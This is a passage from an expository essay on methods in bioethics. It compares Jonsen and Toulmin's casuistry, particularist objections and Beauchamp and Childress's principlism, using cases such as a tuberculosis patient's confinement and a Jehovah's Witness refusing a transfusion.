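Jonsen and Toulmin compared the casuist to a skilled doctor making a diagnosis. The doctor knows many typical cases of disease and asks which of them the patient most resembles. She doesn't deduce the answer, and she may have to change it when the next test comes back. In 1991 Jonsen published a fuller account of how to use this method in hospital ethics. *Casuistry* (Tallmon, 2001) explains that account in detail.

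The casuist begins by describing the case. The early casuists had a standard list of questions: who, what, when, where, why, how and by what means. Jonsen's list for hospitals has four headings: the medical facts, the patient's preferences, the patient's quality of life, and the context, such as money and family. Each heading leads to more questions. If the patient wants to stop treatment, the casuist asks whether she understands what will happen and whether anyone is pressuring her. By the end, he should be able to say which maxims conflict. Maxims are short practical rules, such as "do no harm" and "relieve suffering whenever possible".

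Next he looks for a paradigm case, one whose verdict is clear enough to judge other cases against. He then orders the other cases by how much they differ from it. Jonsen's example is a series of cases about stopping life support. It starts with a patient whose brain has died, because nobody has a duty to treat a dead body. Patients in a persistent vegetative state come next, followed by patients with diminished mental capacity. Almost everyone agrees about the first case, and people disagree more about each later one.

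The casuist can then compare the new case with the paradigm. Arras imagines the director of a nursing home who wants to find out why some patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat. The patients cannot give informed consent. The Nazi experiments are the paradigm of wrongful research, and they suggest that researchers must always have the subject's consent. But the director wants to film people eating, while the Nazis exposed their victims to lethal cold. The research would also take place in a regulated home, with the families' consent and oversight by an ethics committee. Arras thinks these differences might justify the study without the patients' own consent. The casuist uses details like these to work out how much consent matters compared with the benefits of research, rather than deciding in advance.

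Finally, the casuist says how confident he is, and he should be less confident the further the new case is from the paradigm. Jonsen and Toulmin described the rules that casuists use as "general but not universal or invariable", because they hold with certainty only in typical conditions. They also thought that a good moral argument is more like a rope than a chain, because it can lose a strand and still hold. If the director's study turned out to be less useful than he hoped, it might still be acceptable because it was harmless and the families approved.

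### The patient who would not stay in his room

Arras tells the story of one hospital patient twice. The short version, which he based on the experience of his colleague Nancy Dubler, is typical of the case studies that bioethicists had been using. Mr Jones is a patient at a public hospital in the Bronx. He injects drugs, and he has HIV and a drug-resistant form of tuberculosis that could kill people who come into casual contact with him. He insists on leaving his room to wander the corridors and the lobby, and the staff, who are afraid that he will infect someone, must decide whether they may lock him in.

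A casuist who knew only this would probably think of quarantine. The paradigm case is a person who knows he has a deadly infectious disease and keeps mixing with other people. Mr Jones's case closely resembles it, so the casuist could say with some confidence that the hospital may lock him in.

In the longer version, Arras calls the patient AB, a forty-two-year-old man. An ambulance crew found him wandering and disoriented with a tourniquet still on his arm. He had been in hospital twice in the previous three months but had received only three or four weeks of interrupted treatment. His tuberculosis responded to every drug in January but was resistant to two by March. The staff put him in an isolation room and promised him a television and a telephone. He got neither, so he went to look for them. The room was cold, and he complained about that too. After staff found him in the lobby, the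 nurses took away his clothes. He wandered off again, and the doctor on duty had a guard handcuff him to the bed by his hands and feet. Blankets were scarce, and the nurses felt they could not spare any more for this particular patient.

The next morning he was back in the lobby. The hospital obtained a detention order and posted a guard at his door, at a cost of about $100,000 a year. The doctor in charge of him had never seen or spoken to him, because she was pregnant and afraid of catching tuberculosis, and the hospital had no effective masks. AB began to refuse some of his drugs. At least one refusal made sense, because he objected to a painful injection into the muscle but accepted the same drug through a vein. After about a week, the staff moved him to a warmer room with a television and a working telephone. After four weeks, his fever had gone and his last three sputum tests were negative,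 but an X-ray still showed a large shadow on his lung. He was pulling out his drips and talking about leaving.

Arras does not take AB through Jonsen's steps, but the longer version has enough detail to do so. The table places AB, at two points in his stay, between two invented paradigm cases. In one, a patient is careless about infecting others although the hospital has treated him well. In the other, a patient has completely recovered.

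| | Careless patient | AB in the first days | AB after four weeks | Recovered patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can he infect others? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not now, but he might relapse | No |
| Is his room tolerable? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has the hospital tried milder measures? | Yes, and they failed | Hardly | Yes, with mixed results | It has no need to |
| May the hospital confine him? | Clearly yes | Yes, but not in these conditions | Uncertain | Clearly no |

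In the first days, AB is like the careless patient in that he could infect everyone else in the lobby, so the hospital may still insist that he stay in isolation. But unlike the careless patient, AB still has excuses, and the staff could have found him a blanket and plugged in a telephone before using force. The handcuffs fit a different paradigm, in which staff punish a patient they dislike. Arras thinks the nurses may have crossed the line between exasperation and abuse, and a casuist could be confident that tying a feverish man to a bed in a freezing room was wrong.

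After four weeks it is harder to know what to do. The negative tests are a reason to let AB go, but he has a history of not finishing treatment, and tuberculosis can come back in a more resistant form after half a course of drugs. The danger now is mostly to people he might meet later, and it depends on what happens to him outside the hospital. Anyone who confined him at this point should admit to being unsure.

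The fuller description leaves the first verdict in place, since a man with infectious tuberculosis still should not be in the lobby. But asking only whether the staff may lock him in now seems inadequate, because they also have to ask what they owe a patient they have isolated and what the hospital may ask of a pregnant doctor it has not given a mask. Arras adds that many patients like AB are homeless and poor, and that society may be partly to blame for their failure to follow a demanding treatment because it gives them so little support.

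A utilitarian or a Kantian could also ask about the blankets and use all of these facts. Arras is criticizing what philosophers usually did. Apart from legal cases, the cases in the bioethics literature rarely ran to more than a few paragraphs, and doctors and other professionals tended to supply them. People who expect to resolve a case mainly by applying a theory have less reason to ask for more detail.

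### Casuistry with and without principles

Jonsen and Toulmin disagreed about the role of principles. For Jonsen, a paradigm is a case to which a principle applies most clearly and powerfully, and the casuist uses that principle to work out which facts to look for in the next case. Toulmin thought that principles only remind people of what was important in past decisions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arras compares principles as Toulmin saw them to a ribbon that people wrap around decisions they have already made. Jonsen and Toulmin's joint book is closer to Jonsen's position, since its definition of casuistry includes maxims.

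Toulmin's distrust of rules came partly from a television report about a disabled young woman. Her benefits did not cover her rent and food, so she ran a telephone answering service from her bed. When the local Social Security office found out, it cut her benefits and ordered her to repay some of what she had received. She killed herself. The reporter concluded that "there should be a rule to prevent this kind of thing from happening". Toulmin was struck that the reporter wanted another rule rather than discretion for the office to bend its existing ones.

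The story is a good argument for discretion but a weaker one against principles. An official with discretion could have treated the woman even more harshly. To use discretion well, he would have to see that benefits exist to help people live, which is a general thought about benefits as well as a perception about her.

Arras makes a similar objection to what he calls "hard core" casuistry. People may have formed the principle of medical confidentiality by thinking about particular cases, but it can still guide them in new ones. A doctor who has never faced the problem can use it to see that she needs a good reason before telling a man about his wife's test results. Arras also points out that the historical casuists took principles from the Bible, ancient philosophy and other sources, and tried to fit them to difficult circumstances.

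The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has given the most sophisticated defence of the radical position. He is a particularist, which means he thinks sound moral judgment does not depend on general principles, because a feature that counts against one act may count for another. For example, the pleasure a party would bring is a reason to hold it, but a bully's pleasure makes the bullying worse.

Dancy's disagreement with W. D. Ross is clearest in the familiar case of a householder who is hiding Jews when the Nazis knock at the door. Both philosophers think he should lie. Ross thinks the dishonesty still counts against the lie, but saving lives matters far more. Dancy thinks there may be no reason against the lie at all, and that deceiving the Nazis may even count in its favour. Arras concludes in his encyclopedia entry that the difference between the two views is small in practice.

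Ross and Dancy differ more when somebody asks for a justification. Ross can say that lying is generally wrong and then explain why this case is an exception. Dancy can describe the situation and say how its features together support a judgment, but he cannot appeal to a rule, and he dislikes "browbeating" people with principles. A patient's son who disagrees with the doctor may find this unsatisfying, particularly if he weighs the features differently.

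Particularism also creates a problem for casuists. If deception made an earlier act wrong, they expect it to count against a similar act today. But if it could just as easily count in favour, the earlier case gives them no reason to decide the new one the same way. Other particularists, such as Mark Lance and Margaret Little, avoid this problem by allowing generalisations about standard conditions, which casuists can use. They would say that lying is wrong in ordinary circumstances, and that someone who knows this knows something real about lying, even though having Nazis at the door is not an ordinary circumstance.

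The philosopher Robert Fullinwider rejects theory for more practical reasons. He says the right way to think about public policy is to think about public policy, and he calls philosophical theory "cloudland". On this view, someone deciding how to share out donated kidneys should study how waiting lists work, the relevant law and what patients consider fair. Fullinwider recommends the casuists and the ancient sophists as models because they paid close attention to context and tried to persuade real audiences. He thinks casuistry can also meet people's need to organise their moral thinking and give one another reasons.

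A person can take this advice without accepting Dancy's claims about lying. She could even believe a moral theory, as long as she didn't use it in the committee's discussions. Fullinwider would have her rely instead on common sense morality and existing institutions, though critics worry that this makes it hard to criticise those institutions.

### Which likenesses matter

Any two cases are alike in countless ways. AB and the careless patient both have tuberculosis, and they might also share a birthday. A casuist ignores the birthday because he had some idea of what is morally relevant before he compared the cases. Arras likens analogy to an engine that needs a steering wheel, meaning that something else has to direct it.

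In *Narrative and Casuistry*, Miller (1994) uses an example to show how much can depend on the choice of precedent. In 1938, Henry Davis, a writer on moral theology, considered whether surgeons may remove a woman's fallopian tube when an embryo has lodged in it. The embryo inevitably dies. Davis had two precedents. In one, a doctor crushes a child's skull during birth to save the mother, which Davis's tradition forbade as doing evil to achieve good. In the other, a surgeon removes a cancerous uterus from a pregnant woman, which the tradition allowed because the surgeon foresees the death of the fetus but does not intend it. Davis consulted doctors who had experience of the condition, decided that removing the tube was more like removing the uterus, and concluded that it was permissible.

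Davis compared the cases carefully, but to choose between the precedents he also had to rely on the general moral belief that it matters whether a death is intended, which many people reject. A consequentialist might see no important difference between the precedents, because in both the woman lives and the fetus or child dies. Even people who agree that intention matters could argue about which operation Davis's case resembles.

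Jonsen can accept most of this objection because he attaches principles to his paradigm cases. The principle explains why a paradigm case is clear and which features of the next case the casuist should examine. His casuistry is therefore much closer than Toulmin's to working from principles, but it does not commit him to a moral theory. Davis needed the belief that an intended death is worse than a merely foreseen one, and people can hold that belief without a theory.

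Jonsen compares a new case with a single paradigm and a line of cases leading away from it. The bioethicist Carson Strong has suggested comparing it with two or more paradigms instead. This helps address the complaint that casuists can get whatever answer they like by choosing a convenient paradigm, since they must also consider inconvenient ones.

A casuist considering whether a hospital should overrule parents who refuse cancer treatment for their young daughter can compare two paradigm cases. In one, the parents refuse a simple blood transfusion that would almost certainly save the child, and the hospital should overrule them. In the other, the parents refuse a painful experimental treatment that has almost no chance of working, and the hospital should respect their decision. Comparing these verdicts suggests that the chance of success and the amount of suffering are important, and the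 casuist does not need to start from a stated principle to reach that conclusion.

The casuist still has to decide how much each feature matters. If the daughter's treatment is very likely to work but will be very painful, it is closer to the transfusion in its chance of success and closer to the experimental treatment in the pain it causes. Using two paradigms has the advantage of making this difficulty clear, but does not remove it. He could look for a third case in between, and sometimes he will find one that everyone agrees on.

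### Who decides what the case is

Before anyone can compare a case with a paradigm, somebody has to say what kind of case it is. The staff saw AB as a case of an uncooperative patient, but a social worker might have called it a case of neglect. Arras gives other examples in which the label already favours one side. Doctors who disagree with a pregnant patient may speak of a conflict between mother and fetus, which hides their own conflict with her. Some people describe stopping a patient's tube feeding as killing, and others describe it as withdrawing a treatment that does no good. Once people agree on the description, they may have little left to argue about.

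A new description of a case can end a dispute. Dubler joined a discussion in an intensive care unit about a family who wanted to scale back a patient's treatment. Some staff objected that the unit existed to provide aggressive care. Dubler suggested that the real question was how to provide hospice care inside an intensive care unit, and both sides welcomed this as a way out. They did not need a theory, or even a new principle. But her success also shows how much influence a person has when others accept her description of the case.

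Jonsen's four headings offer some protection, because a casuist who has to ask about context and quality of life cannot simply accept a doctor's account of the medical facts. In the case of AB, he should at least have discovered that the room was cold. Arras also wants ethicists to help assemble the facts of the case by listening to social workers and others, instead of waiting for doctors and nurses to supply them.

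Miller doubts that listening to more people is enough. The casuist would still not know whose concerns should prevail when they clash, and people outside the profession often have to adopt its vocabulary to be heard. Miller also sees a tension between long stories and paradigms. A paradigm is useful because it is simple and everyone can see its point, but a story is complicated and people disagree about what it means, and as we learn more about AB, he resembles other people less.

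This is a real difficulty, but it also affects philosophers who try to deduce verdicts from a theory. They must describe the facts first, as Arthur Caplan complained in 1980. Casuists at least make the description an explicit step that others can challenge.

### Whose paradigms?

Toulmin himself supplied some of the best evidence that casuists depend on shared values. His *Equity and Principles* draws on Peter Stein's history of Roman law. For about the first three hundred years, priests called pontiffs settled disputes in Rome without citing general rules or even giving reasons. The Romans trusted them because the city was small and its people had much the same ideas about justice. As Rome grew, it needed more judges, whom people trusted less, and it ruled foreigners who had their own customs, so the Romans came to rely on rules.

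Toulmin admitted that modern societies are more like imperial Rome than early Rome. He hoped people might recover some of the old trust within groups larger than a family but smaller than a nation, such as professions, though he called his hopes frail. If casuistry needs that kind of trust, it may work well among the staff of one hospital but badly among the citizens of a large country.

*Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* raises a related objection. Jonsen and Toulmin rely on phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, to explain how the casuist judges which comparisons are sound. But a wise person has to consider what is worth pursuing or protecting in a case, as well as its details. The article argues that paying attention to cases is unlikely to bring people to a consensus unless they agree about what is worth pursuing or protecting.

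Arras describes a seventeen-year-old Latina with HIV who wants to have a baby, at a time when the chance of infecting the child was about thirty per cent. Her doctors might compare her to a parent who exposes a child to mortal danger for no good reason. Her family might compare her to a couple who decide to have children despite an inherited disease, a choice many people consider private. A fuller description of her life might bring the two sides closer, but Arras warns that greater sensitivity to cultural differences often breaks up a consensus instead of creating one.

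Abortion is harder still. Toulmin thought that people could discuss it temperately as long as they weighed the rights and interests in each situation, and he blamed absolute principles for the deadlock. But someone who believes that an embryo has the same moral status as a child will take the killing of a child as the paradigm. He thinks the case is very clear, and he has not reached that judgment by ignoring the details of a woman's situation in favour of an abstraction.

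Strong argues that casuists need agreement only on the paradigms that bear on the case in front of them, not a society with uniform views. People who will never agree about abortion can agree that the Nazi experiments were wrong, and a Catholic nurse and a utilitarian doctor could easily agree that AB should have had a blanket. With the seventeen-year-old, the doctors would first have to find out which cases she and her family consider clear.

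## The view that shared principles are enough

People who disagree about which cases are clear may still agree that a doctor should respect her patients' choices and avoid harming them. Norms like these are mid-level principles, more general than a verdict about one case and less general than a moral theory. Principlism works from four such principles without ranking them in advance. Beauchamp and Childress set out the method in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979; ninth edition, 2026), and their critics named it.

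### One book from two theories

By 1975, Beauchamp and James Childress, a scholar of religious ethics, were both at Georgetown University, where they lectured on ethical theory in a short course for doctors, nurses, scientists and journalists. Childress and Kahn recall in *In Memoriam*, a tribute to Beauchamp, that the course presented the two lecturers as adversaries, with Beauchamp as a rule utilitarian and Childress, a Christian influenced by W. D. Ross, as a rule deontologist. Both had accepted the prevailing view that one had to choose between the two kinds of theory.

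When they discussed medicine, however, they found they could defend the same principles. A rule utilitarian can support informed consent because patients who decide for themselves generally fare better and trust their doctors more. A deontologist can support it because operating without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. The two can write a chapter on consent together without first agreeing on a moral theory.

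Bioethics had little common ground at the time. Arras (2017), in *Methods in Bioethics*, points out that its two founding figures, Joseph Fletcher and Paul Ramsey, were moral theologians. Fletcher welcomed almost every new technology, while Ramsey condemned abortion, euthanasia and assisted reproduction. Both argued from Christian premises that many citizens did not share. Four principles with no stated origin in any church or philosophy were easier to accept. Clinicians also liked having a structure for discussions that might otherwise have seemed like loose talk about values.

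Beauchamp and Childress passed each chapter back and forth, sometimes five or six times, until both were satisfied. They report that they rarely disagreed about a conclusion. They had the most trouble with hard paternalism, which means overriding a competent person's informed choice for her own good, and they admit they "tiptoed" through the subject. One would expect a utilitarian and a deontologist to disagree here, so their theories may have mattered more than the finished book suggests.

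### Four principles and a refused transfusion

Respect for autonomy requires doctors to respect the decisions of people who can make their own. Nonmaleficence requires them not to cause harm. Beneficence requires them to provide benefits and balance these against risks and costs, and justice requires them to distribute all three fairly. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), treats each principle as a heading for a group of norms. The principles support more specific rules, such as those about telling the truth and keeping confidences, but the rules cannot simply be deduced from them.

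Like Ross's duties, each principle is binding prima facie, meaning it holds unless a weightier one conflicts with it. It is therefore weaker than an absolute rule but stronger than a rule of thumb. Arras illustrates the difference with the advice to hit a tennis ball to your opponent's backhand. A player who ignores this advice because her opponent is Serena Williams has nothing to apologise for. A psychiatrist who breaks a patient's confidence to warn someone the patient has threatened to kill may be doing the right thing, but he is setting aside a real duty.

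Suppose a forty-year-old man comes into hospital bleeding internally after a road accident. He will almost certainly die without a blood transfusion. He is awake and understands this, but he refuses because he is a Jehovah's Witness and believes that God forbids transfusions.

Respect for autonomy counts against forcing blood on him. It also requires the doctors to explain the danger, make sure he has understood it, and find out whether the relative at his bedside is pressing him to refuse. Beneficence counts in favour of the transfusion, which would save his life. Nonmaleficence is harder to apply. Holding him down would harm him, and he would regard the blood itself as a grave injury, but his death would be a harm too, even if the doctors only allowed it. Justice might matter if the surgeons could operate without blood but would take so long that other patients had to wait.

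So far the principles have only identified what the doctors should consider. One way to reach a decision is specification, which means making a principle precise enough for a particular type of case. Beauchamp and Childress took the idea from the philosopher Henry Richardson. The doctors could specify respect for autonomy as a duty to respect a competent adult's informed and voluntary refusal of treatment for himself, even if he will die without it. They could then specify beneficence as a duty to provide life-saving treatment unless the patient has refused it in this way. The two norms no longer conflict, and under them the doctors should not transfuse.

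The words "for himself" exclude parents who refuse a transfusion for their child, and "competent" excludes a patient who is delirious from loss of blood. The specified rule is a new norm, so the doctors need a reason to prefer it to another, such as a rule that they may override any refusal that would be fatal. They could point out that they already let competent patients refuse chemotherapy, and that it would be hard to explain why transfusions are different. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept the rule without agreeing about why people's choices matter.

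Now suppose the man is unconscious. He has a card in his wallet refusing blood, but he signed it nine years ago, and his sister says he has since left the faith. The doctors can't tell from the rule whether the card still counts as his refusal. They may have to use balancing, which means deciding which principle should take priority in this case. If they transfuse him and the card is still valid, they will have violated his deepest convictions, but if they withhold blood and his sister is right, he will die for a belief he had given up. Many doctors would conclude that beneficence matters more here because the evidence of a refusal is doubtful and death is irreversible.

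A devout friend might answer that damnation is irreversible too. Balancing, like Ross's theory, cannot settle this disagreement. Beauchamp and Childress took the worry seriously and, according to Arras, came to treat balancing as a last resort and placed conditions on it. For example, the doctors should first check whether an alternative would respect both principles, such as giving other fluids to keep the man alive while they telephone his congregation.

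Richardson thinks that a well-reasoned specification can always replace balancing. The doctors could add the clause "unless there is good evidence that the patient has changed his mind" to their rule. But Arras asks what would lead anyone to add such a clause other than the competing values that the balancer weighs. The doctors would be adding this one because they had already decided that a doubtful refusal counts for less than a life. In cases like this, specification may only move the conflict from the verdict to the wording of the rule. Writing the rule down is still useful, because the next team can apply it and the man's friend can see what he is objecting to.

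### Clouser and Gert's objection

In 1990 the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert published *A Critique of Principlism*, which remains the best-known attack on the method. They argued that the so-called principles are names for collections of loosely related things to consider. Such a checklist might stop a doctor from overlooking something, but it does not tell her what to do. *Compassionate Principlism* quotes their further complaint that there is "no moral theory that ties the 'principles' together", and traces each principle to a different source: beneficence to Mill, autonomy to Kant, justice to Rawls, and nonmaleficence to Mill and to Gert himself.

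If they are right, a doctor who decides between autonomy and beneficence is in effect choosing between Kant and Mill. She has no theory to guide that choice and may not realise she is making it. The disagreement between theories would then remain, hidden in Beauchamp and Childress's list of principles.

Gert instead offered his own system, in which the point of morality is to reduce the amount of evil in the world. He thought all rational people could endorse ten rules for doing so. *Intelligence and Moral Development* lists them. Five forbid killing people, causing them pain, disabling them, and depriving them of freedom or of pleasure. The other five forbid deceiving and cheating, and require people to keep their promises, obey the law and do their duty. A person may break a rule only if he would publicly advocate breaking it, which means he would be willing for everyone to know that they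 may do the same in similar circumstances.

Giving the conscious Jehovah's Witness blood by force would deprive him of freedom. To justify it, a doctor would have to want everyone to know that hospitals may override a competent adult's refusal whenever his life is at stake. Some people might accept that, but many would be afraid to go to hospital. Gert's test therefore gives a reason to respect the refusal, while the principle of autonomy alone establishes only that the refusal counts.

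The test is less helpful when the man is unconscious. One rational person could publicly favor having doctors follow any signed card, so that nobody's faith is judged by what a sister says. Another could publicly favor ignoring old cards when there is reason for doubt. To apply the rule "do your duty", a doctor also has to know what her duty is, and in medicine that has always included helping the patient. She therefore seems to need a principle of beneficence, which is not one of the ten rules.

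In reply, Beauchamp agreed that the principles are abstract starting points and said that he and Childress had insisted since 1979 that health care also needs specific rules. He argued that Gert's rules seem to give more guidance only because Gert stated them more specifically, and that no list of principles or rules could cover every possible conflict or resolve conflicts mechanically. He also rejected Clouser and Gert's assumption that morality must rest on a single unified theory, though he conceded that their demand for one was reasonable and deserved a fuller answer than he had given.

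The reply succeeds against Gert's alternative, which also leaves hard cases to judgment. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about how people use the principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John McMillan criticizes newcomers to bioethics for tending to sort a problem under one of the four headings and then declare that autonomy wins. Arras had noticed something similar in the 1980s and called it the "Georgetown mantra". Beauchamp and Childress have repeatedly denied that autonomy has special priority, and they defend overriding it to quarantine people with dangerous infections. But a method can still be partly to blame for its misuse if its authors leave the hardest step, deciding between the principles, to the reader.

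In *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025) use this older dispute to interpret the one over principles for artificial intelligence. They observe that despite opposite starting points, the defenders of theory and the casuists agreed that principles alone do not produce reliable judgments. They think the same is true of the lists of principles in guidelines for medical AI. They add that AI developers lack the common aims and long professional history that help doctors put such principles into practice.

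### From the chart to the common morality

The first edition of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* contained a chart that caused its authors a lot of trouble. It had ethical theories at the top, with arrows leading from theories to principles, from principles to rules, and from rules to judgments about particular cases. Arras describes each level as justified by the levels above it. For instance, Kant's theory might justify respect for autonomy, which justifies a rule that researchers must obtain consent, and that rule justifies the judgment that a certain researcher acted wrongly. Some readers found this reassuring. A doctor who had taken the Georgetown course told Arras that the method was "really objective, based on principles, just like a science".

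The chart fitted badly with the rest of the project. If theories justify the principles, two authors with different theories need to explain why they have the same principles. They had also told the publisher in their 1976 proposal that they would use cases to test the principles, but the chart had no upward arrow. Casuists made this their main objection, and Beauchamp and Childress came to agree with them.

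They replaced the chart with reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls had described in *A Theory of Justice*. People using this method adjust their case judgments, principles and background theories to one another until they cohere. They start from their considered judgments, the ones they are most confident in and least suspect of bias, such as the judgment that racial discrimination is wrong. They then look for principles that fit these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure.

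Someone might begin with the principle that doctors must always save a life if they can. This conflicts with her judgment that nobody should tie down a conscious, competent adult and transfuse him, so she tries "respect every refusal" instead. That conflicts with her judgment about a feverish patient who refuses treatment because he thinks the nurses are poisoning him, so she adds a condition about competence. So far she has adjusted only judgments and principles to each other, which philosophers call narrow reflective equilibrium. If she then draws on psychology or a theory of the person to work out what competence is and why it matters, she is looking for *wide* reflective equilibrium, the kind Beauchamp and Childress endorse. Moral theories can contribute to it, but they are no longer the final authority.

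This left open where the principles come from. Through the third edition, Beauchamp and Childress relied mainly on the claim that different ethical theories converge on them. In the fourth edition (1994), they kept that claim and added that the principles derive from the common morality, the norms that all morally serious people share. These norms include telling the truth and keeping promises, and Beauchamp and Childress think they have gained their authority over time by helping people live well together. *Toward a Global Bioethics* explains that Beauchamp and Childress distinguish this shared core from "particular moralities", such as Talmudic law or a profession's code of conduct, which add content that is not universal.

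The history of medicine suggests that moral conclusions depend heavily on that added content. In 1803 the British physician Thomas Percival considered a patient whose questions "if faithfully answered, might prove fatal to him". Percival, whose book became the model for the American Medical Association's first code of ethics, thought that telling this patient the truth would be a gross wrong and that his right to it was "suspended, and even annihilated". Beauchamp acknowledges that traditional medical ethics neglected autonomy and justice, and that he and Childress chose those two principles partly to correct this.

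A defender of the common morality can point out that Percival did recognise a right to the truth, since only a right that exists can be suspended. On this reading, he shared the norm with modern doctors but balanced it differently. That is plausible, but if Percival and a modern oncologist both accept the common morality, they cannot use it to decide which of them is right about the dying patient. Their answers depend on how much weight they give to honesty, and they disagree about that. Culture affects even the meaning of a principle. Arras compares American law on abortion, which gave women a nearly absolute right and little public support, with German law, which limited the right more but offered women services and funding. Lawyers in both countries could say they were respecting autonomy.

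### Arras's question

Reflective equilibrium normally leaves everything open to revision. Even a judgment that seems certain may have to change if it conflicts with enough of a person's other beliefs. Beauchamp and Childress make an exception for the common morality, which they treat as a foundation. Arras asked why, since its norms look very like the considered judgments from which Rawls began, and Rawls thought that even those might need revising.

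One motive for the exception is the fear that coherence is not enough. A slaveholder could have had a consistent set of prejudices, and we would like a fixed point from which to say he was wrong. Arras understood the motive but doubted that calling the norms foundational achieves much. Anyone seeking wide reflective equilibrium must already consider the judgment that cruelty is wrong, and will give it great weight because she is so sure of it. It is unclear what further support she gains by declaring in advance that she will never revise it. Arras also doubted that any set of norms has remained unchanged over time.

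Beauchamp and Childress could answer that they exempt only very general norms from revision and leave every specification open to it. People have changed their minds about what doctors should tell the dying, but hardly anyone has ever rejected honesty altogether. This makes the exemption easier to believe, but also less important. "Tell the truth" is secure because it is too general to settle what a doctor should tell the patient with cancer, and a rule that specifies it for her case is as open to revision as any other.

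Arras also objected to the method's name. In wide reflective equilibrium, a belief's influence depends on how confident people are of it, whether it is a principle, a theory or a judgment about a case, so it is hard to see why Beauchamp and Childress should still give principles priority. In answering the casuists, they had adopted so much of casuistry that the two methods differed only in emphasis. This may help practitioners, since a hospital committee can begin with a principle or a similar case, whichever its members find clearer, and use the other as a check.

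### A survey of the common morality

Beauchamp and Childress suggested that researchers could investigate whether the common morality contains their principles. Christen, Ineichen and Tanner investigated this in Switzerland in *How "moral" are the principles of biomedical ethics?* (2014). They reasoned that if the principles belong to a universal morality, people should regard them as highly moral whether they are thinking about hospitals or banks.

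They first used published literature, expert interviews and a small survey of professionals to choose fourteen values that matter in medicine and fourteen that matter in business and finance. The medical list included autonomy, nonmaleficence, justice and care (used in place of beneficence because the German word for care is more familiar). It also included honesty, loyalty, reputation and cost-effectiveness. Eight values, including nonmaleficence, appeared on both lists. Each value came with three examples of behaviour so that respondents would understand it the same way.

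After the researchers removed careless and incomplete responses, the medical survey had 317 participants and the business survey had 247. Most were students in their twenties, and under a third of each group had work experience in the field. Participants rated every value on four six-point scales: moral to non-moral, community-oriented to self-oriented, cooperative to competitive, and principle-focused to consequentialist. The survey defined a moral value as one that is claimed to be universally valid and whose corresponding actions people judge right or wrong. Ratings on the first three scales tended to rise and fall together, with average correlations of 0.52 in medicine and 0.61 in business. Their correlations with the fourth scale averaged only 0.25 and 0.34, so the researchers left that scale out when they grouped values with similar ratings.

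| | Medicine | Business and finance |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 317 | 247 |
| Values consistently grouped as moral | Respect, loyalty, responsibility, honesty | Respect, loyalty, responsibility, fairness, nonmaleficence |
| Values consistently grouped as non-moral | Cost-effectiveness, reputation, performance | Profitability, reputation, performance, competition |

None of the four principles was in the moral group in medicine, although nonmaleficence was in business. Autonomy did worst and was nearly grouped with cost-effectiveness and reputation. Christen and colleagues concluded that their results conflict with the common morality hypothesis. They suggested that doctors learn to see some harms as justified, such as surgical incisions, and that students who meet the principles mainly in dilemmas may stop thinking of them as clear moral demands.

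The study is a weak test of Beauchamp and Childress's claim that morally serious people accept a norm of respecting others' choices. The survey instead asked how people classify the value of autonomy, and two of the three scales counted a value as less moral if it was self-oriented or competitive. Autonomy is about individuals running their own lives, so a respondent could easily have called it self-oriented while believing that no doctor may treat a patient against her will. Christen and colleagues note that broad values such as respect might include some of the narrower ones, although respondents did not rate respect and autonomy alike. The study also did not compare respondents from different cultures, which a test of a claim about all of humanity would require.

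### Principles for medicine alone

Perhaps the four principles don't need a universal morality behind them. Brännmark (2018), in *The independence of medical ethics*, argues that medical ethicists should look only for principles that suit medicine. The opposing view, which he calls unitarian, is that a single moral core underlies every area of life. A unitarian who likes the four principles will still ask whether they fit some more general morality, while Brännmark would ask only whether they are reasonable given what doctors, nurses, patients and families do.

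On Brännmark's approach, it might always be wrong for doctors to lie to patients but permissible for parents to lie to a child too young to cope with the truth. A unitarian would look for a general feature that explains the difference. Brännmark replies that there may not be one, and that people can agree on both rules without agreeing on what distinguishes a parent from a doctor. Similarly, the rules about killing in hospitals and in war may be separate, rather than two applications of one prohibition.

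He gives three arguments. The first starts from the familiar point that no moral theory has won general acceptance, which he treats as a reason to doubt that there is a single system to discover. He observes that Beauchamp and Childress already make little use of general theory, so their framework is in practice specific to medicine.

His second argument concerns intuitions, which moral philosophers use to test principles. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed that people develop skilled intuitions only in environments regular enough to learn from, and only if they can practise and get feedback on their decisions. Medicine arguably meets these conditions, but human action in general does not. Brännmark infers that an experienced nurse's sense of what is right on her ward deserves more trust than a philosopher's reaction to an invented case about a runaway tram.

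The inference is weaker than it looks. A nurse who misjudges a dose soon finds out, but it is much less clear what would show her that she had misjudged a patient's right to refuse blood. If the patient dies, a colleague who favoured the transfusion will count the death as evidence of a mistake, but she will not. In Percival's time, plenty of experience with dying patients seems to have made doctors more confident about deceiving them.

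Brännmark's third argument is that moral principles are supposed to help people reason together, so people must be able to understand them and see how they apply. Patients and nurses can relate to a rule about patients and nurses more easily than to one about rational agents in general, and they can see what accepting it commits them to. This is probably the strongest of his three arguments, at least for a hospital that has to explain its decisions to families, and it does not depend on whether a true general theory exists.

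Medicine cannot be entirely self-contained, however. The price of a drug depends on patent law, for example, so medical ethics overlaps with business ethics. Brännmark accepts this and recommends working "sideways" towards coherence between fields instead of upwards to a general theory. He also allows medical ethicists to borrow ideas from elsewhere. They have needed to do so because respect for patients' autonomy was largely missing from the profession's own tradition. A doctor in 1803 who asked only which principles suited medicine as he knew it could easily have agreed with Percival.

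## The view that groups can agree on outcomes and leave theory aside

John Stuart Mill's view of moral agreement helps explain how a utilitarian and a deontologist could write a book on medical ethics together. In his 1838 essay on Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, Mill wrote that happiness is too complex and indefinite to aim at directly, so people pursue it through secondary ends. He added that people who disagree about the ultimate standard often agree about these ends, because human beings are "more nearly of one nature, than of one opinion about their own nature". For example, a utilitarian doctor and a religious one may give quite different reasons why suffering is bad, but both will want to relieve a patient's pain.

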